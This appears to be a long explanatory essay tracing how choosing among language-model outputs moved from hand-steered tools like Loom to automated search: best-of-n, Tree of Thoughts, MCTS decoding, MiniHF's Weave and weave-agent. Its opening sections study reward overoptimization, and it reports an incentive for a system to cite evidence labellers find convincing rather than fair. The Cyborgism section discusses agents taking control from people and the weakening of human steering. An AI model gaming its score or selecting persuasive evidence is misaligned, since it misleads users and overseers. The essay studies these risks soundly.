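In experiments, raising n eventually made results worse, although these assumptions imply that a larger n always helps, even if the gains shrink. Meena's replies made less sense with 400 candidates than with 20, and the maths verifier's results got worse beyond 400. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used reinforcement learning to optimize summaries increasingly hard against an early reward model. Labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores went with worse-liked summaries. This is reward overoptimization, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises.

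Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough text would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then selected answers using a small model and checked with the gold model whether the answers had really improved.

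For best-of-n, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the divergence in nats, and α and β are constants that depend on the small model and its training data. The term αd is the gain from selection, and βd² is the damage, which grows faster. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β.

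With made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3, which takes about 22,000 candidates, and to zero at about 24 million. The gain declines slowly as n grows because each extra nat of divergence takes nearly three times as many candidates. A program that stops at 64 candidates may never reach the peak if its score is reasonably good.

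Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), and needed far more divergence to produce the same gain or damage. They concluded that divergence shouldn't be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't make overoptimization noticeably worse, which surprised the researchers.

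Random error in the score can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues worked out the case in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise. Selection then favors some samples only because of their noise, but true quality still rises whenever the score does. For true quality to fall, the score's errors must be worse among the highest-scoring texts, which may include unusual answers absent from the reward model's training data.

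The main weakness of this experiment is that the gold model isn't a person and makes its own mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues also found a decline with human labellers, which suggests that the basic effect is real but doesn't confirm the exact formula.

### Later work and remedies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that some newer methods, which train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. With GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

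Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how strongly one can safely select for a learned reward, given the amount of preference data. They proved that, under simplified assumptions, the best possible gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence in nats. More selection helps until about K = ln M. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further gains, and more selection risks making results worse.

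The part of the limit that depends on the divergence K is σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and it applies even with unlimited data. For best-of-eight, K is 1.20, so this part is 1.55 standard deviations, and selecting with a perfect score would gain 1.42. With a perfect score, best-of-n therefore gains nearly as much as its divergence allows, so most of the room for improvement is in the score.

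Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model in place of people. Theirs had 70 billion parameters, and they tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, and it held for both best-of-n and another way of shifting the output.

For best-of-n, the divergence is roughly ln n − 1. If the safe limit on divergence grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, then n can grow roughly in proportion to M. Doubling both would improve quality only slightly, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the largest possible gain by about 41%.

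Aouad and colleagues describe limiting the divergence as the consensus remedy, which for best-of-n means choosing a smaller n. They also point to work on ensembles, which combine several reward models so that exploiting one model's errors is not enough, and on pessimism, which lowers uncertain scores. These remedies reduce the damage, but a limited amount of preference data still caps the gain.

### How this differs from a person choosing

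A reward model can score 60,000 candidates for one prompt, while janus sometimes read just over a hundred continuations before picking one. The model also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas Stiennon's labellers disagreed with one another on about a third of the news summaries.

However, a reward model's standard is fixed when training ends. A Loom user who has seen the same trick three times can start rejecting it, but a reward model that overrates long summaries will keep overrating them. Researchers can correct this only by collecting new comparisons and training again. Stiennon and colleagues did this several times, and their later reward models learned partly from summaries that best-of-n had selected using earlier reward models. Lambert also stresses that comparisons should come from the current family of models, since different models write differently.

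A score can also inherit labellers' weaknesses. Lambert lists their tendencies to judge a text by its opening and to reward length and flattery, all of which can pass into the trained model. Nakano and colleagues warned that their system had an incentive to pick references that labellers would find convincing, even when they weren't a fair sample of the evidence.

A Loom user makes such mistakes too. They may choose hastily or while tired, their judgment can change as the story develops, and they may regret a choice a few pages later. But someone writing for themselves chooses by their own taste, whereas a reward model's score estimates the taste of labellers who never saw the text.

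## 2023: automated tree search over reasoning steps

Best-of-n sampling evaluates only finished outputs, while a Loom user judges each paragraph as it appears. In 2023, several research groups had a program evaluate partial solutions after every step and drop the unpromising ones.

The best-known version is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton and Google DeepMind. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, both to write the steps and to judge them. GPT-4 received no extra training for this.

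### The parts of Tree of Thoughts

A "thought" is a piece of text that makes one step towards a solution. The problem plus the thoughts so far is a state, or partial solution. Someone applying the method has to decide four things.

Yao and colleagues start by choosing the size of a step, which should be small enough for the model to produce several different good ones and large enough for it to tell whether a step helps. A whole book is usually too big and a single token too small. They used a few words for crosswords, one equation for an arithmetic game and a short plan for a writing task. The designer fixes the size before the search begins, whereas janus picked each new branching point while reading.

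The program can generate candidate next steps by sampling several independently, which works well when a step is a paragraph, because two samples will rarely match. When a step is only a word or a line, it's better to ask the model for a list of different next steps, because the earlier items are in its context and it can avoid repeating them. Loom normally branched by independent sampling.

The third decision is how to judge the states. The program can ask the model to rate each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The model reasons in words first, trying a few quick continuations and using common sense to rule out hopeless states. The program can also show the model several states together and have it vote for the most promising. Yao and colleagues recommended voting when a quality is hard to score in isolation, such as whether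 a passage is coherent. A Loom operator's choice is more like a vote, since they read the alternatives side by side. With either method, the program can ask several times and combine the answers.

The last decision is the order of the search. Breadth-first search goes like this:

1. Start with the problem as the only state.
2. Generate several next steps from every state the program has kept.
3. Judge all the new states and keep the best b of them.
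4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then write out the answer from the best state.

Depth-first search follows the most promising state as far as it goes. If the model assigns a state a value below a threshold, the program discards that branch, backtracks to the parent state and tries the next-best step. It also backtracks after reaching a final step.

Only the depth-first version returns to earlier choices. The breadth-first version permanently discards states, as beam search does, but chooses which to discard by the model's judgement instead of its probabilities. It can keep a second-best state in case the best one fails. A Loom user can reopen an abandoned branch at any time because the tree is saved on disk.

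### One puzzle, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Each thought is an equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result, so three thoughts finish a puzzle.

Take 4, 9, 10 and 13, an example that Yao and colleagues used. The program asks the model for possible first steps. Suppose it lists these six:

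| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, 4 × (9 − 3) |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | No |

The program doesn't show the model the last column. For each row, it asks the model three times whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For the first row, the model will probably find 4 × (10 − 4) and answer "sure". For 4, 13 and 90, it may decide that 90 is too big. For 5, 10 and 13, it could easily answer "maybe", because a few quick attempts give 28, 18 and 8, which don't rule out 24.

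Yao and colleagues kept the best five states at each step. For a smaller example, suppose the program keeps only the first two rows. It drops the state 3, 4 and 9, which also leads to a solution, but this does no harm because both states it keeps do too.

From 4, 4 and 10 the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 4 = 16 and 4 + 4 = 8. From 6, 9 and 13 it might propose 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 + 9 = 15. The steps 10 − 4 = 6 and 13 − 9 = 4 both leave 4 and 6. The other three leave 10 and 16, 8 and 10, or 13 and 15, and no single operation turns any of those pairs into 24. The program keeps the two states with 4 and 6, which result from the same two subtractions in opposite orders. The third step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model writes the answer as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

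Chain-of-thought prompting also produces three equations, but in a single run. If the first is 4 + 9 = 13, no later equations can lead to a correct answer. About 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation.

### The results in 2023

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them.

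| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, one attempt | 7.3% | |
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4.0% | |
| Chain of thought, most common answer of 100 | 9.0% | |
| Direct answer, up to 10 corrections | 27% | |
| Direct answer, any of 100 correct | 33% | $0.13 |
| Chain of thought, any of 100 correct | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 state | 45% | |
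| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 states | 74% | $0.74 |

The 4% success rate comes from one attempt per puzzle, while the 74% comes from a search that made hundreds of calls to the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that the search visited about 70 states per puzzle, with four calls for each, and probably used more than 100 times the compute of one chain-of-thought answer.

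The fairer baseline is 49%, the share of puzzles for which at least one of 100 attempts was right. This standard would be unrealistic for most tasks, because someone would have to recognise the right attempt, but here a few lines of code can check the arithmetic.

The 49% is also surprisingly low, because 100 attempts would solve 98% of the puzzles if each puzzle had the same 4% chance of success per attempt. The model must have had almost no chance on about half the puzzles, probably because it kept making the same bad first moves. Asking the model for a list of different first moves avoids this, which may explain much of the gain.

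Dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.00 per solved puzzle for Tree of Thoughts and $0.96 for the 100 chains of thought. However, Tree of Thoughts solved puzzles that the 100 chains didn't.

The token counts published for Tree of Thoughts don't match its published price of $0.74 per puzzle. Yao and colleagues list 5,500 tokens written and 1,400 read per puzzle, which comes to $0.37 at GPT-4's prices then (6 cents per thousand tokens written and 3 cents per thousand read). Reading about 14,000 tokens would bring the total to $0.74, so the 1,400 may be a slip by a factor of ten. The higher count makes sense because the program resends its instructions with every call. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), a newer search method solved 81% of the puzzles using 15,300 tokens per puzzle, which its developers still counted as fewer than Tree of Thoughts used.

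Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, which solved 19% of the puzzles with search and 3% with chain of thought. The system solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, but only 31% with the roles swapped, so proposing good steps was the harder part of this game. In Loom, by contrast, the model does nearly all the proposing and a person does the judging.

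The size of the gain varies between tests. In *Chain or tree?* (2025), which used 100 randomly chosen puzzles, Tree of Thoughts solved 36% and chain of thought 28%. Developers have also moved much of the trying and checking into the model by training it to reason at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one such model, notes that the model's long reasoning can still get stuck on a wrong path and suggests that MCTS could complement it.

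### Writing and crosswords

Another test resembled what people did with Loom. The model received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. The program generated five plans and had the model vote five times for the best. It then generated five passages from the winning plan and had the model vote again, so the two choices among five made 4.6 bits of selection.

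GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the Tree of Thoughts passages an average of 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for direct answers. Some of the researchers also compared passages without knowing which method had produced them, preferring Tree of Thoughts in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21, and finding the other 38 about equal. They had a stake in the outcome, but the blind comparison limits how much that could matter. When the model revised a direct answer up to five times, the average rose to 7.67, so rewriting one draft worked about as well on this task as choosing among several.

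Tree of Thoughts used depth-first search, with a limit of 100 steps, on 20 five-by-five crosswords. It got 60% of the words right and solved four puzzles, while chain of thought got under 16% of the words right.

A version without backtracking got only 20% of the words right. Yao and colleagues took this as confirmation that backtracking matters, but that version also stopped after 20 steps, so the shorter search may explain some of the difference.

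GPT-4's judgement was the weak point on small crosswords. These puzzles use rare words, and GPT-4 took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling. Errors like this sometimes led the program to prune a correct grid. The program also didn't always choose the best grid it had reached. Choosing the best one for each puzzle would have solved seven puzzles instead of four.

### Monte Carlo tree search

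Tree of Thoughts spends its effort according to a fixed plan, such as five states per step. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) decides after every trial where to try next. For each branch it stores Q, the average value of the trials that went through the branch, and N, the number of those trials. Many versions also use P, the probability that the model gave the branch in the first place. One trial has four stages:

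1. Selection. The program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score, until it reaches a node that it hasn't explored.
2. Expansion. It adds the model's likely continuations of that node as new branches.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how good a finished text from that node would be. Older versions played a random trial through to the end, hence the name "Monte Carlo". Many newer ones use a value function.
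4. Backup. It passes the estimate back up the path and updates Q and N for every branch on the way.

After a set number of trials, the program usually takes the branch with the most visits, moves there and starts again.

The score used in the selection stage is:

score = Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N)

Q favours branches that have done well so far. The second term is a bonus that is larger for branches with high probability under the model and few visits. It shrinks with each visit to the branch and grows slowly with visits to its siblings. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

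Suppose c is 1 and the parent has had four visits, so the square root of that count is 2. Branch A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and three visits. It scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.80. Branch B has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.4 and one visit. It scores 0.45 + 0.4 × 2/2 = 0.85. Although A has done better so far, the program tries B next because one visit is little evidence of B's value.

If the new trial of B returns 0.35, B's average falls to 0.40 over two visits, and the parent now has five visits. A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.70, so the program goes back to A. It may return to B much later, once A's bonus has shrunk.

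An older rule does not include P. Its bonus, c√(ln N(parent)/N), is infinite for an unvisited branch, so the program must try every branch once. This is manageable in the Game of 24, where four numbers allow at most 36 first steps, but not when each branch is one of tens of thousands of tokens. With P in the formula, the program may never visit an improbable token. Leblond and colleagues had used the rule with P for translation two years before Tree of Thoughts.

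Text suits this kind of search because, as *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) points out, returning to an earlier step only requires copying the earlier text. In many other settings, a program can't undo its actions without a simulation of the world. Loom's branching also relies on copying earlier text.

Averaging differs from hand selection. Dull chapters below a branch lower its average, but a writer who finds one excellent chapter there won't think less of the branch because of them. Leblond and colleagues also described a version that stores the best value found below a branch instead of the average, which is closer to how a writer would choose.

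### Reusing the value model from preference training

MCTS needs a way to value unfinished text. In *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), Liu, Cohen and colleagues at the University of Washington and Meta pointed out that developers often already had one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training a model on human preferences, trains two models together. One writes the text, and the other estimates, from the text so far, how much reward the finished text will earn. After training, developers normally kept only the first.

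Liu and colleagues kept both the policy and value models and used them to run MCTS for every token, usually with 50 trials and up to 50 branches per node. Ordinary MCTS starts new branches at a Q of zero, but the value estimates here could be in the tens. A branch with one visit and a Q of 20 would then stay ahead of untried branches throughout the search, because with c = 1 the exploration bonus is at most about 7 after 50 visits. To keep the search from just following its first guess, they started each new branch at its parent's value.

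In one task, the model had to continue a gloomy opening in a positive way. After "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", its most probable next token was "bad", which led to a negative sentence. The search looked a few steps ahead and chose "person" instead, which led to a positive sentence.

The share of successful positive continuations rose from 52% to 87%, and the share of negative continuations for cheerful openings from 65% to 91%. Best-of-50, with the value model as the judge, scored 51% and 66%, about the same as a single sample. If about half of the samples for an opening are positive, a competent judge will almost always find one among 50, so either the samples for each opening were nearly all alike or the value model ranked finished texts poorly. In the second case, the test was unfair to best-of-n.

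Human judges more often chose the search's output as having the intended sentiment, by 49% to 27% for positive texts and 47% to 29% for negative ones. But they more often found the ordinary samples on topic, by 44% to 37% and 50% to 30% respectively. Maximising a single score seems to have made the search's output less relevant.

The gains were much smaller on broader goals. For a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, search raised the average reward from 1.72 to 1.75, and human judges preferred the replies produced with search by a margin of 5 points. Replacing the value model with the ordinary reward model, which usually learns only from finished texts, lowered the reward to 1.70. Using the value model to choose each token without building a tree lowered it to 0.89.

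With S trials per token, the search takes roughly 2S times as long as ordinary sampling, or 100 times as long with 50 trials. Reusing part of each tree for the next token saves some of that time.

### Training a value function from outcomes

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) objected that Tree of Thoughts relies on a strong model that can judge its own work. They trained a separate value function instead. They modeled their method on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself.

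The researchers first trained a small model, usually Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on solved examples of a task. The model then wrote many solutions to the training problems, and each solution received a reward based on its outcome, such as whether the answer was right. The value function was trained to predict that reward from every intermediate step. It learned which partial solutions tended to end well for this model, as a Loom operator might after many hours of working with the same model.

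On the Game of 24, with the same small model proposing steps and breadth-first search, the choice of judge made a large difference:

| Judge of the steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| The small model, by prompting | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, by prompting | 21.0% |
| The trained value function | 64.8% |

GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than the trained judge, so training on the task mattered more than general ability. These figures aren't comparable with Yao and colleagues' 74% because the models and test puzzles differ.

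A better judge allowed deeper search. Tree of Thoughts had stopped at about 10 steps, and Feng and colleagues reached 64. In chess endgames, where trees were up to 50 moves deep, a tiny model won 58% of games without search, 68% with breadth-first search and 97% with MCTS. On school maths problems, which need only a few steps, breadth-first search and MCTS did about equally well, at 52.5% and 51.9%. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens and a learned judge reached 52.3%, an early sign of the dispute over whether tree search beats plain sampling when both use the same amount of compute.

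Like AlphaZero, the system could also learn from its own searches. Feng and colleagues trained the small model to imitate the successful solutions that MCTS had found, then updated the value function. After one round, the model solved 47.9% of the school maths problems without search, up from 41.4%, so training had given it some of the benefit of search. With search, the updated model and value function solved 56.5%, up from 51.9%.

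Their trees were more rigid than an operator's. When the program expanded a node, it sampled a fixed number of next steps and never added more, whereas an operator who dislikes the first continuations can ask for others. On the Game of 24, raising the fixed number from 6 to 50 increased the success rate of MCTS from 42% to 75%. The main version of MCTS also couldn't undo a step once it had committed to it, although another version restarted from the beginning each time.

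### What the operator does that the programs don't

All these programs propose, judge and extend branches much as janus did, but a human operator can do things they can't. The operator can type a word or half a sentence to steer the next batch, while the programs search only among texts the model generates. The operator can also join two storylines, which these trees don't allow because each node has a single parent. A writer may want to keep several endings. Reynolds and McDonell built their interface for exploring such non-linear fiction, but the automated methods are designed to return one answer.

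The largest difference is that a human operator can change the aim along the way, as janus expected to do, whereas an automated tree search fixes it before the first step. A fixed aim is no drawback in the Game of 24, where the target never changes, but being able to change the aim is much of the reason for choosing a story's branches by hand.

The ability to change the aim during a search would be harder to add to some of these methods than to others. In MCTS, every stored Q is an average of judgements made under the old aim, so the program would have to judge the whole tree again if the aim changed. A trained value function would need retraining, unless it had learned to take the aim as an input. Tree of Thoughts could adapt more easily, since its standard is a written instruction that someone could edit between steps. Yao and colleagues noted that people can read the intermediate steps,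 which gives them more opportunity for control, but their program ran without human control. Loom's tree holds text without scores, so a user who changes their mind only has to reread it. Weave, a later branching tool that learns to choose for its user, tried to combine human and automated selection.

### Where the researchers say the idea came from

Yao and colleagues trace their method to the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. In this tree, each branch is an operation that changes the partial solution, and heuristics, or rules of thumb, suggest which branch to take. Newell, Shaw and Simon implemented the idea in a program, the General Problem Solver, in 1959.

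Yao and colleagues also drew on game-playing programs and psychology. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, used heuristics that people had programmed, while DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used heuristics it had learned. Yao and colleagues presented a language model's reasoning in words as a third kind of heuristic. They also compared ordinary text generation to the fast, automatic thinking that psychologists call System 1, and tree search to the slow, deliberate thinking called System 2.

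Tree of Thoughts cites 44 works, but none is about Loom or any other steering tool, and none is by Reynolds or McDonell. The closest connection is chain-of-thought prompting, which Tree of Thoughts generalises. janus says they wrote about it in 2020, but Yao and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Wei and others for it. Tree of Thoughts has a documented origin elsewhere, so it counts as an independent development.

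The origins of the two systems with value functions are even clearer. Liu and colleagues credit the AlphaGo programs and cite Leblond and colleagues among earlier users of MCTS on text. Feng and colleagues name AlphaZero in their title and say their work extends Tree of Thoughts and *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), which applied MCTS to reasoning steps.

That last paper appeared in May 2023, as did Tree of Thoughts and Jieyi Long's similarly named *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*. Three such papers in one month suggest that, once models could write and judge their own steps, tree search was an obvious thing to try for anyone who knew the older work on games and planning.

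## 2023 to 2024: a branching writing tool that learns to choose for its user

The builders of the 2023 tree searches took their methods from game-playing programs and older work on problem solving. Loom's users had also considered letting a program choose for them. In February 2023, *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees and janus, gave reasons not to. The same year, a developer who knew Loom built a writing tool in which a program could choose among the branches.

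### Keeping the person in charge

Kees and janus were responding to OpenAI's plan for alignment research, in which language models would do more and more of the work while people mostly supervised. A base model like GPT-3 is badly suited to that role because it doesn't pursue a goal, becomes incoherent over long texts, has little information about its own situation (such as the date), and behaves erratically. Replacing a researcher with such a model would require fixing all four problems, and Kees and janus thought that doing so would go a long way towards building an autonomous agent, a system that has goals and chooses its actions to achieve them. They expected such agents eventually to take control of the future from people, unless people coordinated to prevent it.

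Their alternative was to leave the model as it was and have a person supply what it lacked. They called the combination a "cyborg", and their test for it was whether "the human is the only one steering". This is stricter than requiring a person to be in control. Someone who gives a program an order and waits for the result may be able to switch it off, but doesn't steer the steps in between. Kees and janus called a program that carries out orders a genie and one that answers questions an oracle. They thought both needed nearly the same abilities as an agent, since even a good oracle has to break a question into parts and avoid getting lost.

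Loom was their main example of a tool that passes the test. A person using it shapes the text toward their own aims by pruning branches, and learns what the model tends to do by reading many continuations of the same opening.

The essay's list of the model's advantages over people includes that someone can "branch" its chains of thought. Tree of Thoughts automated this three months later. The essay gives no algorithm and leaves the choice of branches to a person, so it is at most an earlier mention of the idea.

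### Why useful tools drift towards agency

Kees and janus compared AI systems by how useful and how agentic they are. Making Wikipedia more accurate would make it more useful but no more agentic. ChatGPT can summarise a subject by itself, which makes it more agentic than Wikipedia and, in some ways, more useful. The ideal system would be very useful and barely agentic, but they found this hard to imagine because nearly every way of making a system more useful seems to involve some agency.

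Their example is a missile. An engineer can make it more accurate by improving its shape or allowing finer adjustments to its angle, but only up to a point, because nobody can fully predict the wind or the vibrations. An onboard computer that corrects the missile's course gets past that limit by moving a little of the goal-directed behaviour from the person to the machine.

Features that show more branches, or show them more clearly, improve Loom, but the time a person has to read limits how much they help. A program that discards the worst branches before anyone sees them gets past this limit by taking over part of the choosing.

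Kees and janus expected people to automate the user's choices even in a tool that had kept the user in charge. They wrote that it would always be "really tempting to collect data about that human-generated agency and automate it", because automation saves effort and lets people do far more of the same work.

Their own plans included a similar proposal to train the model on data from people using it as cyborgs, so that it would fit the way its user thinks, perhaps with a separate model for each person. They acknowledged in a footnote that this could end up making the model more agentic. janus also wanted to collect human feedback during ordinary use and train on it.

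Training blurs the distinction between a model that offers better continuations and a program that chooses among them. Suppose one in eight continuations is good enough to keep. Finding one takes eight candidates on average, or 3 bits of selection. If training on the operator's past choices raises the share to one in two, the operator needs only 1 bit to get text that is as good as before. The model now does the other 2 bits of selection, even though nobody has built a program to choose.

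Another of their suggestions fits the argument better. A smaller, cheaper model could search a short way ahead and estimate what sort of text would follow. The person would see the estimates and still choose.

They also worried that other researchers would use such tools to speed up AI development in general. They proposed avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup, then restricting access if that wasn't enough, and giving up on a direction if its risks grew too great. They admitted that these barriers would probably become less effective as the tools improved.

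### MiniHF and its evaluator

MiniHF is a set of programs for running and training language models on one's own computer. John David Pressman, who publishes code under the name JD-P, developed it with others. Starlog, a site of machine-written summaries of software projects, lists its main parts as a web interface for generating text and collecting data, a search algorithm called Weave, and scripts for further training.

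The interface follows Loom, with two models behind it. The generator writes the continuations, and the evaluator judges them.

According to its model card, *minihf_evaluator_mistral_7b_v0.1*, one version of the evaluator is a small add-on to Mistral 7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters. Training left the original model's parameters unchanged and adjusted a much smaller set of new ones. The card's example of a correct prompt is "Does 2 + 2 = 4?", so the evaluator answers questions about a text.

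The program can turn such answers into scores. It asks a yes-or-no question and, instead of taking the answer at face value, compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no":

score = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1 and the score is 1.39. Even odds give a score of zero. The score is finer-grained than the ratings "sure", "likely" and "impossible" in Tree of Thoughts, because two passages that would both get a "yes" can have different scores.

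*Weave Agent Specification* (JD-P, 2024), a design for a later program, proposed asking several questions and combining the answers with something like Bayes' theorem. Suppose the starting odds are even and the answers to three questions give odds of 4 to 1, 3 to 1 and 1 to 2. If the answers are independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 3 × ½, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. But the answers are seldom independent. A passage that gets a favorable answer to one question will probably get one to the next, so the combined probability is likely to be too extreme.

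As with Tree of Thoughts, a user can change the standard by rewriting the question. But the answer depends on how the model interprets the question, which may differ from what the user meant.

### Weave

Weave applies Monte Carlo tree search to passages of text. The generator writes the passages and the evaluator scores them. The user can let the search run and then continue choosing branches by hand from the resulting tree.

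In December 2024, JD-P (2024) published a program that calls Weave. By default, the search has a budget of 72 candidate passages of up to 256 tokens each, with at most 24 in a round and 16 from any one point. It looks up to three passages ahead and keeps one path at a time.

Seventy-two passages of that length come to about 18,400 tokens. In ordinary English that would be nearly 14,000 words, or about an hour of reading. The program uses this many tokens in a single step.

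MiniHF's README explains why its developers went beyond Loom. According to a copy hosted on another site, Loom-like tools "want to be tree searches" because someone who uses one for long enough starts to recognise which branches are worth keeping, gets tired of choosing them, and wants to distil that judgment into a reward model. Kees and janus had described the same temptation and warned against giving in to it, but MiniHF's developers treated it as a reason to build the next feature.

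A single heavy user might produce enough data for this. janus's longest branch was about 300 pages, which makes 900 choices at three paragraphs to a page. With four candidates for each paragraph, each choice gives three comparisons between the kept paragraph and a rejected one, or 2,700 in all. The rest of the 10,000-page tree would add many more. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. That figure is hard to compare directly with the 2,700, because three comparisons from one choice contain less information than three from separate choices.

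The harder problem is interpreting the comparisons. An operator may have rejected a well-written paragraph only because it made the mentor kind in a story that needed him treacherous. A reward model trained on this choice could learn to score kind mentors lower in every story. The developers would have to record the reason for each choice, or hope that such reasons cancelled out over thousands of choices and left something like general taste.

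Tuning MiniHF's evaluator on a user's own choices was still a plan and had not been tested. The version on the model card was trained on 100,000 examples, 90% from FLAN, a public collection of tasks with instructions and answers, and 10% from Dolly, a set written by Databricks employees. None of this data came from people choosing branches, so Weave applied the judgment of a model trained to answer questions in general rather than its user's.

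### Weave and Tree of Thoughts

In the same copy of the README, the developers say they designed Weave before they read Tree of Thoughts. They wrote this afterwards and had an interest in being first. Dated versions of the code could support their claim, but couldn't show what they had heard from others.

Weave's design makes the statement plausible. Unlike Tree of Thoughts, Weave uses Monte Carlo tree search and a separate evaluator, and a group copying Tree of Thoughts would have had little reason to change both. The projects also began with different problems. Yao and colleagues wanted a model to solve puzzles that it usually failed on the first attempt, whereas MiniHF's developers no longer wanted to choose paragraphs themselves.

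So the two were probably independent of each other. Weave still took its algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, from game programs, and it drew on Loom for its interface and for the observation that someone choosing branches by hand is already carrying out a search.

This small transfer counts as documented under the standard set out earlier, because the automatic method's developers name a steering tool as the source of part of it. It shows that a steering tool could lead its users to automated search, but it is no evidence that the searches at DeepMind, Princeton or Meta came about in the same way.

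### From a writing tool to an agent

JD-P later built weave-agent, a program that pursues a task on its own. The December 2024 program is a version of weave-agent and imports the Weave search function directly. This reused code links a tool for writers to an autonomous agent in two steps.

Weave-agent works by extending one long Python file. The program feeds the text of this file to a language model, and the model writes the next block of code. Weave searches over candidates for each block, with a separate list of questions for each type of block. The framework then checks that the block is valid code. In each cycle, the agent does roughly the following:

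1. It collects observations and a reminder of its tasks.
2. It writes out its reasoning about the situation, beginning with whether its last action did what it expected.
3. It writes an action as a program and runs it.
4. It writes down what it expects to see if the action has worked.
5. It writes tests for this, runs them and records the outcome.

A comment at the top of the file credits three earlier agents: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action; Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing programs; and Cradle, which controls a computer through code for mouse and keyboard. It also credits janus for the idea of a "diegetic interface". In film, "diegetic" describes things that exist inside the story, such as music from a radio that the characters can hear. A Python file gives the model a natural setting in which almost anything can happen, and reminds it that its own point of view lies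 outside whatever it is looking at. Users of base models worry about the model confusing the two, because it continues whatever kind of document it seems to be in.

The credit to janus is therefore for a lesson about framing text. The selection method draws more on Loom, by way of MiniHF, and the agent's basic cycle of reasoning and acting came from other researchers.

### Who sets the goals in weave-agent

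The May 2024 specification puts a planner above the search. The planner receives the user's goal as an expectation with a list of tests. The example is a dataset of drawings made from text characters, with nine yes-or-no questions as its tests. Some can be checked by running a command, such as whether the data file is valid. Others need judgment, such as whether the drawings' source respects copyright law.

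The plan starts out empty. The program prompts the model to predict whether the plan would pass the tests if carried out. The model predicts that it would not, diagnoses the problem, and inserts a first step, creating a project folder, with its own expectation and tests. The loop repeats until the model predicts that the whole plan will pass. The agent then carries out the plan, checks the real results after each step, and goes back to planning if something unexpected happens.

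A person writes the goal, but the model writes the intermediate steps and the tests for them. In Tree of Thoughts, a human designer worded the standard. Here the model sets part of the standard it has to meet, and Kees and janus wanted to avoid that sort of system.

People complained that chatbots made things up and were hard to control, and JD-P thought agents could be more reliable. A user who has delegated a task isn't waiting for each reply, so the agent can use more computation on every decision. It can also follow a narrow plan and abort when it strays, while a chatbot has to stay open to anything a user might want.

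Kees and janus saw delegation as the source of the danger. The disagreement is about whether a program's checks on itself can replace a person's choice at every branch.

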